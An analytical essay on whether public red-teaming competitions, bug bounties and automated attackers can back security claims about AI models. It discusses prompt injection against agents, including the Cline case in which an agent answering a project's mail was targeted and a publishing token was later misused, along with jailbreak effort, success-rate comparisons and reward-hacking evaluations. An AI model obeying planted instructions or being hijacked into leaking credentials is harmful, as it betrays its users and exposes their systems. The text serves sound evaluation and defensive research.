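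Infobae's *Un hacker instala OpenClaw sin permiso en los ordenadores de varios usuarios* (2026) reports that Khan had already made the flaw public by then, and treats his prompt injection as the cause of the attack. The Hacker News is more cautious and notes that nobody knew who was behind the release. A connection is likely because Khan had shown a way to steal the kind of credential that the attacker used, but the attacker could have got the token elsewhere.

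A token that could publish releases still worked on the morning of 17 February, whatever the maintainers had done about the agent by then. They announced that they had revoked it only after the bad release. Sending Khan's text to the agent again would not have revealed this, because the test would have passed if the agent ignored the text, even though anyone who had copied the token could still have used it. After a flaw that exposes credentials, testers have to assume that an attacker took them and check whether they still work.

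Cline then switched to a publishing method in which the registry checks where a release comes from. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs said that maintainers should also turn off publishing with traditional tokens. If a project adds a safer way to publish but leaves the old one open, an attacker who steals another token can still use a variant of the same attack.

A public competition would probably have missed the weakness. It didn't exist before 21 December, and after that an organiser testing Cline would most likely have tested the coding assistant that people install rather than the agent that answered the project's mail.

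### Fixes that nobody retested

The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, but OpenAI then changed the model's safeguards. The institute reportedly couldn't verify the final version, so there is no comparable figure for the changed safeguards.

OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, and its own tests presumably gave it some evidence. But an outsider would want a proper retest, which takes longer than the original test. If experts still needed six hours on average to find a jailbreak after the changes, they would fail to find one in 18 hours only about 5% of the time. So it would take about 18 hours of failed attempts, three times the original effort, to show with reasonable confidence that the changes had helped. Checking that the original jailbreak no longer works takes minutes, but shows only that OpenAI blocked that one.

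Reflection AI lists Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge among the pre-deployment checks on its Beam model. If a developer uses what contestants find to improve a model before release, as intended, the competition's success rate no longer applies to the model that customers get.

Incomplete fixes are an old problem in ordinary software. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation… so far*, Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, counted 18 flaws that attackers had exploited between January and mid-June 2022 before the vendor had a patch. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of the 18 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. Often the vendor had blocked the path that the known attack took but left the underlying mistake in place.

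Her count covers only detected attacks. The problem is worse for AI than for other software, because nobody can yet read a retrained model the way a programmer reads a patch to check whether it removes the cause. The only way to find out whether training against an attack also stopped its variants is to try them, and there may be many, as the Arena's reworded templates showed.

### Repeated rounds

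Results age, so Dziemian and colleagues promised to try to update the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. They also planned to run every model with reasoning both on and off, test each attack more than once, spread attackers more evenly, balance the number of scenarios across the three settings and use more recordings of real agents at work.

All of these changes would improve the next round, and all of them make it harder to compare with the first. If a new model's success rate is half its predecessor's, the model may be better, the scenarios may be harder, or the attackers may have spent their time elsewhere. The figures that Gray Swan's tests have produced since the Arena can't be put on one scale either:

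| Test | What the rate counts | Most resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, published March 2026 | Successes per attempt, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% |
| Benchmark reported in summer 2026 | Breaks within 15 attempts, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% |
| November 2026 competition | Breaks per attempt, 24 models | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% |
| Tracker, December 2026 | Breaks within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% |

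The second and fourth rows may not be comparable, though both allow 15 tries. The tracker ranks Argon first, ahead of Anthropic's models, even though Opus 5's 2.0% would have beaten Argon's 2.3%. Either the tracker's comparison leaves out Opus 5 or it uses different attacks. Different attacks are the more likely explanation, because a change note of 2 December refers to version 2.0 of the prompt injection benchmark.

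The first and third rows define "attempt" differently, although they also look alike. In the Arena, an attempt was one conversation with the agent. The tracker's totals, apparently for the November event, count every message a competitor sent as an attempt, which gives 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts. If a competitor needs five messages to break a model, that is one success in one attempt when counting conversations and one in five when counting messages.

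An organiser could make rounds comparable by entering the same older model in each one. Suppose attacks in the spring succeed 2% of the time against the newest model and 4% against the older one. In the autumn, they succeed 2% of the time against that round's newest model and 8% against the older one. The older model's rate doubled, so the autumn attackers or scenarios were evidently tougher, and the newest model's rate was a quarter of the older model's instead of half. This method assumes that tougher rounds raise every model's rate in the same proportion, which won't be exactly true. It also stops working when the developer withdraws the older model, so the organiser needs two or three older models.

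Without a model like this, a steady success rate could hide progress in defence, because attackers learn between rounds. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's Arena in under a year and earned $10,000, or about $10 per challenge. He is now a much more practised attacker than he was in his first week.

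### Games and bounties that never close

Some platforms have no closing date. In 2025 Gray Swan said its *Proving Ground* released new challenges every Wednesday, covering chatbots, image models, agents and indirect prompt injection. It offered players practice for the prize competitions and a public record they could show to employers. Lakera, another AI security company, runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a secret password.

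Permanent games collect far more attempts than a company could afford to buy, from people with very different ideas. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2026), by Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, used such crowdsourced attacks to build b3, a benchmark that measures how well the model underneath an agent resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues credit b3 with helping to introduce large-scale crowdsourced attacks into agent testing, but note that it doesn't require attacks to stay hidden from the user.

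The game stays open, but the benchmark contains only the attacks players had thought of by a certain date. Like the Arena's collection, it becomes outdated unless somebody keeps adding to it. Players also attack only what the game gives them. Someone who becomes very good at extracting a password from a chatbot has not necessarily learned how to make a coding agent install a program, and nobody pays them to try.

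A standing bug bounty comes closer to testing the actual product. The company pays outsiders for reports at any time, and they attack whatever version it is selling that day. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Attackers can't wait for a standing bounty to close, and a report about a new version can arrive the day after release. For finding flaws, this is probably the best of the methods described here.

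A permanent bug bounty is much less useful for measuring security, because nobody knows how many people tried. If a bounty receives no valid report for six months, 500 skilled people may have tried and failed, or skilled people may have been busy with better-paid work. Anthropic estimated the hours people spent on its two-month bounty, but few permanent programmes will do the same. A buyer who hears that a product has a bug bounty should ask how many reports the company accepted, how long it took to fix the problems and whether anyone attacked the fixes.

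The company also decides which reports qualify. If it pays for hijacked agents but not for stolen publishing tokens, people will look for hijacked agents.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI responded to changing attacks by using an attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. The model's resistance to GPT-Red is probably real progress, but improvement against the attacker used in training is the least surprising kind.

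Results on other people's attacks are more mixed. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, attackers broke GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to TheSpaceLab. The figure was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer had trained it against a very strong attacker, but attackers still broke it about ten times as often as Opus 5.

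The benchmark can't show how much the training helped, because TheSpaceLab didn't include an earlier OpenAI model in its comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol could be much better than GPT-5.5 and still score below Claude. The attack collection would also favour Claude, as the Arena's did, if competitors found many of the attacks on models that behave like GPT-5.6.

A developer can repeat automated training for every version before release, which is one clear advantage over competitions. But the training is still limited to the places it was set up to attack, and whoever published the bad version of Cline did not need to plant text anywhere that day.

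### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's tracker combines several of these methods. The company has written 17 benchmarks so far. It runs new models on them and publishes the results, and had reported on 78 models by early December 2026. It takes its attacks from its competitions (19 since September 2024) and keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which studies the security of machine learning, argues in *No Security Meter for AI* that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, since developers' models can then learn the answers. Keeping the questions private addresses this problem. BIML (2026) advises people to use benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks and never to treat the scores as security ratings. A tracker that tests every model on the same private questions is well suited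 to such comparisons.

It also tests more evenly than a competition, because a program sends the same attacks to every model, while competitors can switch to an easier model. The coverage still has gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra has results for 16 evaluations, GPT-6.2 Sol for nine and Gemini 4 Neon for eight. Fifty-four models have a score for chemical weapons safeguards, but only 20 have one for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. A reader comparing two models has to check that both have results for the same evaluation.

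Some of the headline scores understate what a persistent attacker could do. The chemical and biological scores give the chance of a break within one attempt, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of a break within 15 attempts would be 58% for Neon and 19% for Astra. Attempts aren't independent, so the real figures are probably lower, but according to iAfrica's account of the launch, these safeguards do weaken under sustained pressure. The prompt injection scores already allow 15 attacks, and they range from 2.3% for Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

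Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes BiH lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the AI developers Gray Swan works for, and reports that its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The published results don't obviously favor its partners, since it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia and still ranked an Nvidia model last for prompt injection. But outsiders can't check private questions, so they have to trust Gray Swan's account of how it chose them.

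The tracker also covers only what Gray Swan decides to test, which is mostly how models and agents behave. Even daily runs could miss a customer's own permissions, stored passwords or release process, which is where the damage happened at Cline.

### Fixes tuned to known attacks

Each time organisers test, they pass on more attacks to developers, who can then train their models to resist them. If a developer receives the Arena attacks on its own models and then does better on a test made from similar attacks, some of the improvement will be general and some will come from having seen those techniques before. Keeping the questions private helps only partly, because a developer with 60 examples of the method doesn't need the exact text.

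The same issue affects Gray Swan's own products. On the page for its 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge, Gray Swan promised competitors that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". Forbes BiH later reported that the company uses Arena data to train both Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, its filter. The promise may have covered only that event, or the policy may have changed. Either way, a buyer who sees Cygnal stop nearly every attack from a later Arena event has reason to ask whether competitors had used the same techniques in an earlier one.

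Meanwhile, attackers change their methods. Kolter says they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A defence trained on the shorter attacks of 2025 could block every replayed attack from the old collection and still fail against the new ones.

An organiser can measure how well a fix works against attacks the developer hasn't seen. It would sort the successful attacks by technique, give the developer half of the techniques and hold back the rest. Suppose both halves work 40% of the time before the fix. If the shared half drops to 2% afterwards and the withheld half to 5%, the fix is general. If the withheld half only drops to 35%, the model has mostly learned to recognise the attacks it was shown. The split has to be by technique because a random split would put rewordings of the same attack in both halves, and both success rates would then fall even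 if the fix were not general.

Gray Swan already withholds some of its attacks for future tests. Meanwhile, the developer doesn't have those attacks, and its customers would be using a product with weaknesses that the tester knows about. Withholding the attacks only briefly, and handing them over as soon as the retest is done, would keep most of the benefit.

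## Turning a competition result into a security claim

Most people learn of a competition result from one sentence in a press release, sales pitch or technical report, with most of its conditions left out. Restoring them takes four steps.

The first step is to write down the claim in a form that its author would accept and that is specific enough to check, such as "Our assistant withstood a three-week hacking contest" rather than "our assistant is battle-tested." The next is to list the conditions of the event: the target and its version, which safeguards were on, what attackers could see and where they could put text, the effort spent on this target, what counted as success, and the dates.

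The next step is to remove from the claim everything the event didn't test. The word "secure" usually goes first, because it covers far more than planted text in a simulated inbox. Any condition the organiser hasn't published should count as untested. The last step is to write down what evidence would justify restoring the removed words. If competitors attacked an assistant without its filters, for example, the evidence would be a test with the filters on, preferably run by someone other than the company that sells them.

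### Five common claims

| Claim | Support from a competition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This weakness exists" | Strong | One confirmed success is enough, for the version and settings that competitors attacked. |
| "Model A resists better than model B" | Fair, if the gap is large | Both models faced the same scenarios and much the same crowd, but uneven attention, late entry or different settings can create a small gap or hide one. |
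| "Attackers succeed x% of the time" | Weak | The rate belongs to those competitors under those rules. A different crowd, prize rule or denominator would give a different rate. |
| "A break costs an expert h hours" | Weak, unless several expert teams logged their hours | Crowd hours mix beginners with experts, and luck can make a single search several times shorter or longer than average. |
| "The product is secure" | None | Failed attacks cover only what competitors tried, on the parts they could reach. |

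A competition's success rate supports a claim about what happened in that competition. "Competitors succeeded in 3.2% of attempts" is a fact about the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whereas "attackers succeed 3.2% of the time" is a forecast about people who weren't there. A competition can't show that "the product is secure", because even when every attempt fails, the 3/n upper limit on the success rate covers only attacks like the ones people tried.

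### When a ranking holds

Buyers usually want a ranking of models, and competitions are reasonably good at producing one. But the ranking can be wrong if competitors split their attempts among scenarios differently for each model. Suppose attackers can hijack either of two models in 10% of attempts when it operates a screen and 1% when it writes code. If competitors make half their attempts on model A in the screen scenarios, but only a tenth of their attempts on model B, the overall rates are 5.5% for A and 1.9% for B. Model A then looks almost three times as easy to hijack.

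Models are best compared within each setting. Dziemian and colleagues report that attackers hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is about fifteenfold in both settings, so the mix of scenarios doesn't explain it. For an agent that will operate a screen, the 1.1% is also more relevant than the model's headline rate, which is about half as high.

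Small gaps are much less reliable. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5. If each model drew about 12,000 attempts, those rates mean 120 and 156 successes, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 30. But competitors reword attacks that work. If the successes came in groups of five near-copies, there were only about 24 and 31 independent successes, and luck would produce such a gap about one time in three. Haiku also ran with step-by-step reasoning on, while Sonnet had it off.

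Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoning on too, but that probably didn't cause its poor result, because reasoning helped slightly on Kimi K2.

A few strong competitors can also decide a ranking by concentrating on one model. An organiser can check for this by recalculating the ranking without the most successful competitor, then without the next few. If two models swap places, the gap between them is due more to those competitors than to the models. Outsiders can't run this check on the Arena without the full data.

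A ranking is also less reliable when a model enters late, as GPT-5.1 did in the Arena. Unless every model's rate is available for the last wave alone, it is safer to leave GPT-5.1 out of the ranking than to guess whether its late start raised or lowered its rate.

### A press release for Claude Opus 4.5

A press office might want to write something like this invented sentence about the Arena's best-scoring model: "Claude Opus 4.5 blocks 99.5% of prompt injection attacks, making it the most secure model for AI agents."

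In "blocks 99.5%", every failed attempt counts as a block, including clumsy first tries. So do the cases where the agent did the damage but the user could have noticed. Counting those cases as successful attacks would raise the attack success rate from 0.5% to roughly 2%. The "prompt injection attacks" were single planted texts that had to work in one turn, in 37 scenarios. "Most secure" is a ranking among 13 models from late 2025, and developers have released many since.

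The phrase "for AI agents" is also wrong, because a customer's agent might do better than the Arena figure thanks to its filters, or worse because attackers can put text in more places.

The evidence supports this:

In a public competition in late 2025, people made about 12,000 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.5 with planted text, with its reasoning and any default filters turned off. They succeeded without alerting the user in 0.5% of attempts, and at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Both figures were the lowest among the 13 models tested.

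That is too long for a headline. A shorter version would be "Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest of 13 models to hijack in a public test, though attackers succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios." It still flatters the model and keeps the ranking, which is the best-supported part of the result.

To claim more, Anthropic would need to test the product with its filters on, against people who know the filters are there. It would also need an automated search for attacks on the 24 scenarios that nobody broke. A buyer choosing a model today would need the same evidence about the current version.

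### From hours of effort to an estimate of harm

A developer who wants to use a competition result to decide whether to release a model has to make it part of a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. One kind of safety case is based on the claim that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter, and another on the claim that safeguards keep its dangerous abilities under control. A competition to defeat the safeguards can supply evidence for the second kind.

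*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a whole project. Contractors and participants in a public bug bounty then try to get the assistant to answer them. Each person's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent, which is more than most competitions record.

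The developer measures the delay from bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their totals. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The schedule for updating safeguards needs an adjustment as well. In real use, the developer updates them every 24 hours. A tester with a fresh jailbreak could get every answer before the next update, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

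All of this gives E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If an attacker would make Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, a project that took r/Q days now takes r/Q + E(r) days. The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and p_post the chance with the safeguards on. Safeguards reduce harm because some people give up before they finish. The expected harm is

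R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage per success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The assistant's contribution is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the parts combine. Suppose 100 people a year start a harmful project, and the share willing to spend at least t days on it is e^(−t/30), so they are willing to spend 30 days on average. Anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success. The project takes 60 days without the assistant and 30 with an unprotected one. Competitors found that a jailbreak takes five days of work. Bans delay an attacker by six days over the project, and the developer repairs each jailbreak after ten days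 of use, so a 30-day project needs three jailbreaks.

| Situation | Days needed | People who finish | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 13.5 | 0.68 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 36.8 | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| One jailbreak needed | 35 | 31.1 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| One jailbreak, plus bans | 41 | 25.5 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| Three jailbreaks, plus bans | 51 | 18.3 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

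If each success caused $10 million in damage, the assistant would add about $2.4 million in damage a year with all safeguards working and $11.6 million with none. The five days that competitors measured account for less than a third of the difference. Bans and repair account for the rest, and competitions seldom test either. If the developer repaired jailbreaks after five days instead of ten, the project would take 66 days, and an attacker would do better without the assistant.

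The weakest assumption is that all attackers have to find their own jailbreaks. If somebody posts each new one online, attackers skip the 15 days of searching, the project takes 36 days, and the assistant adds 0.83 successes a year instead of 0.24. An error in the estimate of people's average patience would matter much less, since doubling it to 60 days raises the 0.24 only to 0.30.

To account for attackers sharing jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, with testers searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. They also simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer who promised to fix problems within a month would have had time. They call the one-month period arbitrary and the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs.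 They admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think all of them can be made cautious. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts a year looks doubtful to me, since publicity about a jailbreak could attract new attackers.

The method applies only to harms that take days or weeks of requests. An agent can send a user's passwords to a stranger in one step, before anyone can ban the attacker or fix the weakness. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms to future work, so it isn't obvious how the Arena's results would fit into this kind of safety case.

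### How Reflection AI cites Gray Swan's tests

Reflection AI's November 2026 technical report on its Beam model lists such results under the heading "Predeployment Third Party Assurance Evaluations". "Assurance" is a strong word, and the items under the heading differ in how much assurance they can provide.

Reflection AI commissioned a test from Gray Swan, whose automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Reflection AI distinguishes the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, from the break rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. One success in 200 attempts on every scenario would give an attack success rate of 0.5% and a break rate of 100%, so readers need both.

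In the report, attempts to get help with biological and chemical weapons rarely worked, and Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios. Single attempts also rarely worked in cyber offence, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, but a persistent search could get through in most scenarios. Reflection AI warns that comparisons between models need caution because Gray Swan trained the injection attacker against Claude models.

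The number of scenarios is less clear. The report gives 50 each for biology and chemistry, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 for each. Perhaps Gray Swan drew 50 from a larger pool. "Fewer than half" could therefore mean fewer than 25 or fewer than 75.

Reflection AI describes the Arena, names the organisations behind it and lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. It charts the results, but the accompanying text doesn't explain which round they come from, how much effort went into Beam or how to interpret the rates. The same heading covers Gray Swan's $300,000 bug bounty, for which the report gives no result. Taking part in a test doesn't yet provide assurance, though it is a reason to expect evidence later.

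In its conclusion, Reflection AI writes that Beam "maintains rigorous safety without compromising performance". An automated attacker got through in most scenarios in four of the areas tested, which a reader couldn't tell from that sentence. The company rates Beam's risk as "Limited" mainly for other reasons, such as how little Beam adds to what comparable open models can already do.

Those grounds matter more for Beam than for a hosted assistant because anyone can download Beam. An attacker with his own copy can't be banned, and the developer can't repair a model on someone else's computer. In the invented calculation, the attacker would need only one jailbreak.

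Elsewhere in the report, Reflection AI gives a good example of how to write about failed attacks. It explains that a rate of 0.00% on its own prompt injection tests means "no observed successes in these episodes", not that other attacks would always fail.

In July 2026, Schneier relayed a description of Claude Opus 5 as "the most robust model evaluated". This claim is also careful, because it covers only the models in the test and came with success rates for one attempt and for fifteen. TheSpaceLab's headline that Opus 5 had "crushed" prompt injection attacks left out both the limit and the rates.

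### Who gains from the result

Gray Swan, the Arena's organiser, benefits when every model looks breakable, while a sponsor benefits when its own model does well. The Arena produced results that both could quote.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks which worked on many models suggest "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures", and they call for defences beyond training the model. The advice is sound, since product defences can stop attacks that succeed against the model, but such defences are also part of what Gray Swan sells. The evidence shows that the models share weaknesses, but not that the architecture causes them, because developers may have trained their models in similar ways.

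Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the test. Amazon helped design the scenarios, but when the organisers replayed the collected attacks, 51% worked on its Nova 1 Premier, and only one model did worse. xAI's Grok 4 held up about as well as OpenAI's models, although the paper doesn't name xAI as a partner. These results show no sign that partners got easier treatment, but they can't rule out subtler effects.

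Clymer and colleagues want contracted testers to own no shares in the developer, because someone who profits from a launch may not try hard to stop it. They also want the developer not to train on the testers' attacks beyond its routine repairs, so that the safeguards don't become tuned to those people's habits. Prize competitors easily meet the first condition, but developers generally don't meet the second. For example, Reflection AI trained Beam on failures that its hired testers had found in earlier rounds, which improves the model but makes later results from the same testers look better than they should.

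### The charge of security theater

Critics doubted this kind of evidence before Gray Swan opened its platform. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON in 2023. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect little.

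All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers published specific examples in only half of the cases. Crowds with little time kept to the areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder ones may have gone untested. Developers were also vague about what they had fixed, and the researchers feared that red teaming could turn into "approval-stamping". But in every case, red teaming had found problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss, and the researchers acknowledged that companies may do more in private than they publish.

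They asked every organiser to report at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system had been through. Reporting on resources has improved a good deal. The Arena's organisers published prize money, participants and attempts, and Anthropic estimated the hours behind its two-month bounty. Reflection AI reports 1,500 hours of outside red teaming and describes many other tests. Reporting on repairs has improved less. The Arena's organisers passed the attacks to developers, but their paper doesn't record what the developers changed.

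The biggest gap is still the lack of goals set in advance. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers should decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. The Arena had precise rules for when an attack succeeded but no score at which a model would fail. Reflection AI's account of Gray Swan's tests also gives no score that would have delayed Beam's release. If no result could have counted against a release, a good result is weak support for it, and the criticism that such testing is theater still has some force.

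Governments have also encouraged red teaming. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned it eight times, according to Feffer and colleagues, and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A public competition fits that definition. But the order only directed agencies to write guidelines, and no particular result counted as proof of safety under it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

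If a seller says a competition satisfies a rule or code, a buyer should ask to see the clause. Holding the event can satisfy a clause that only requires red teaming, even if competitors break the model within an hour. If the clause requires the developer to keep risk below some level, the competition is only part of the safety case, and the developer still has to supply the rest.
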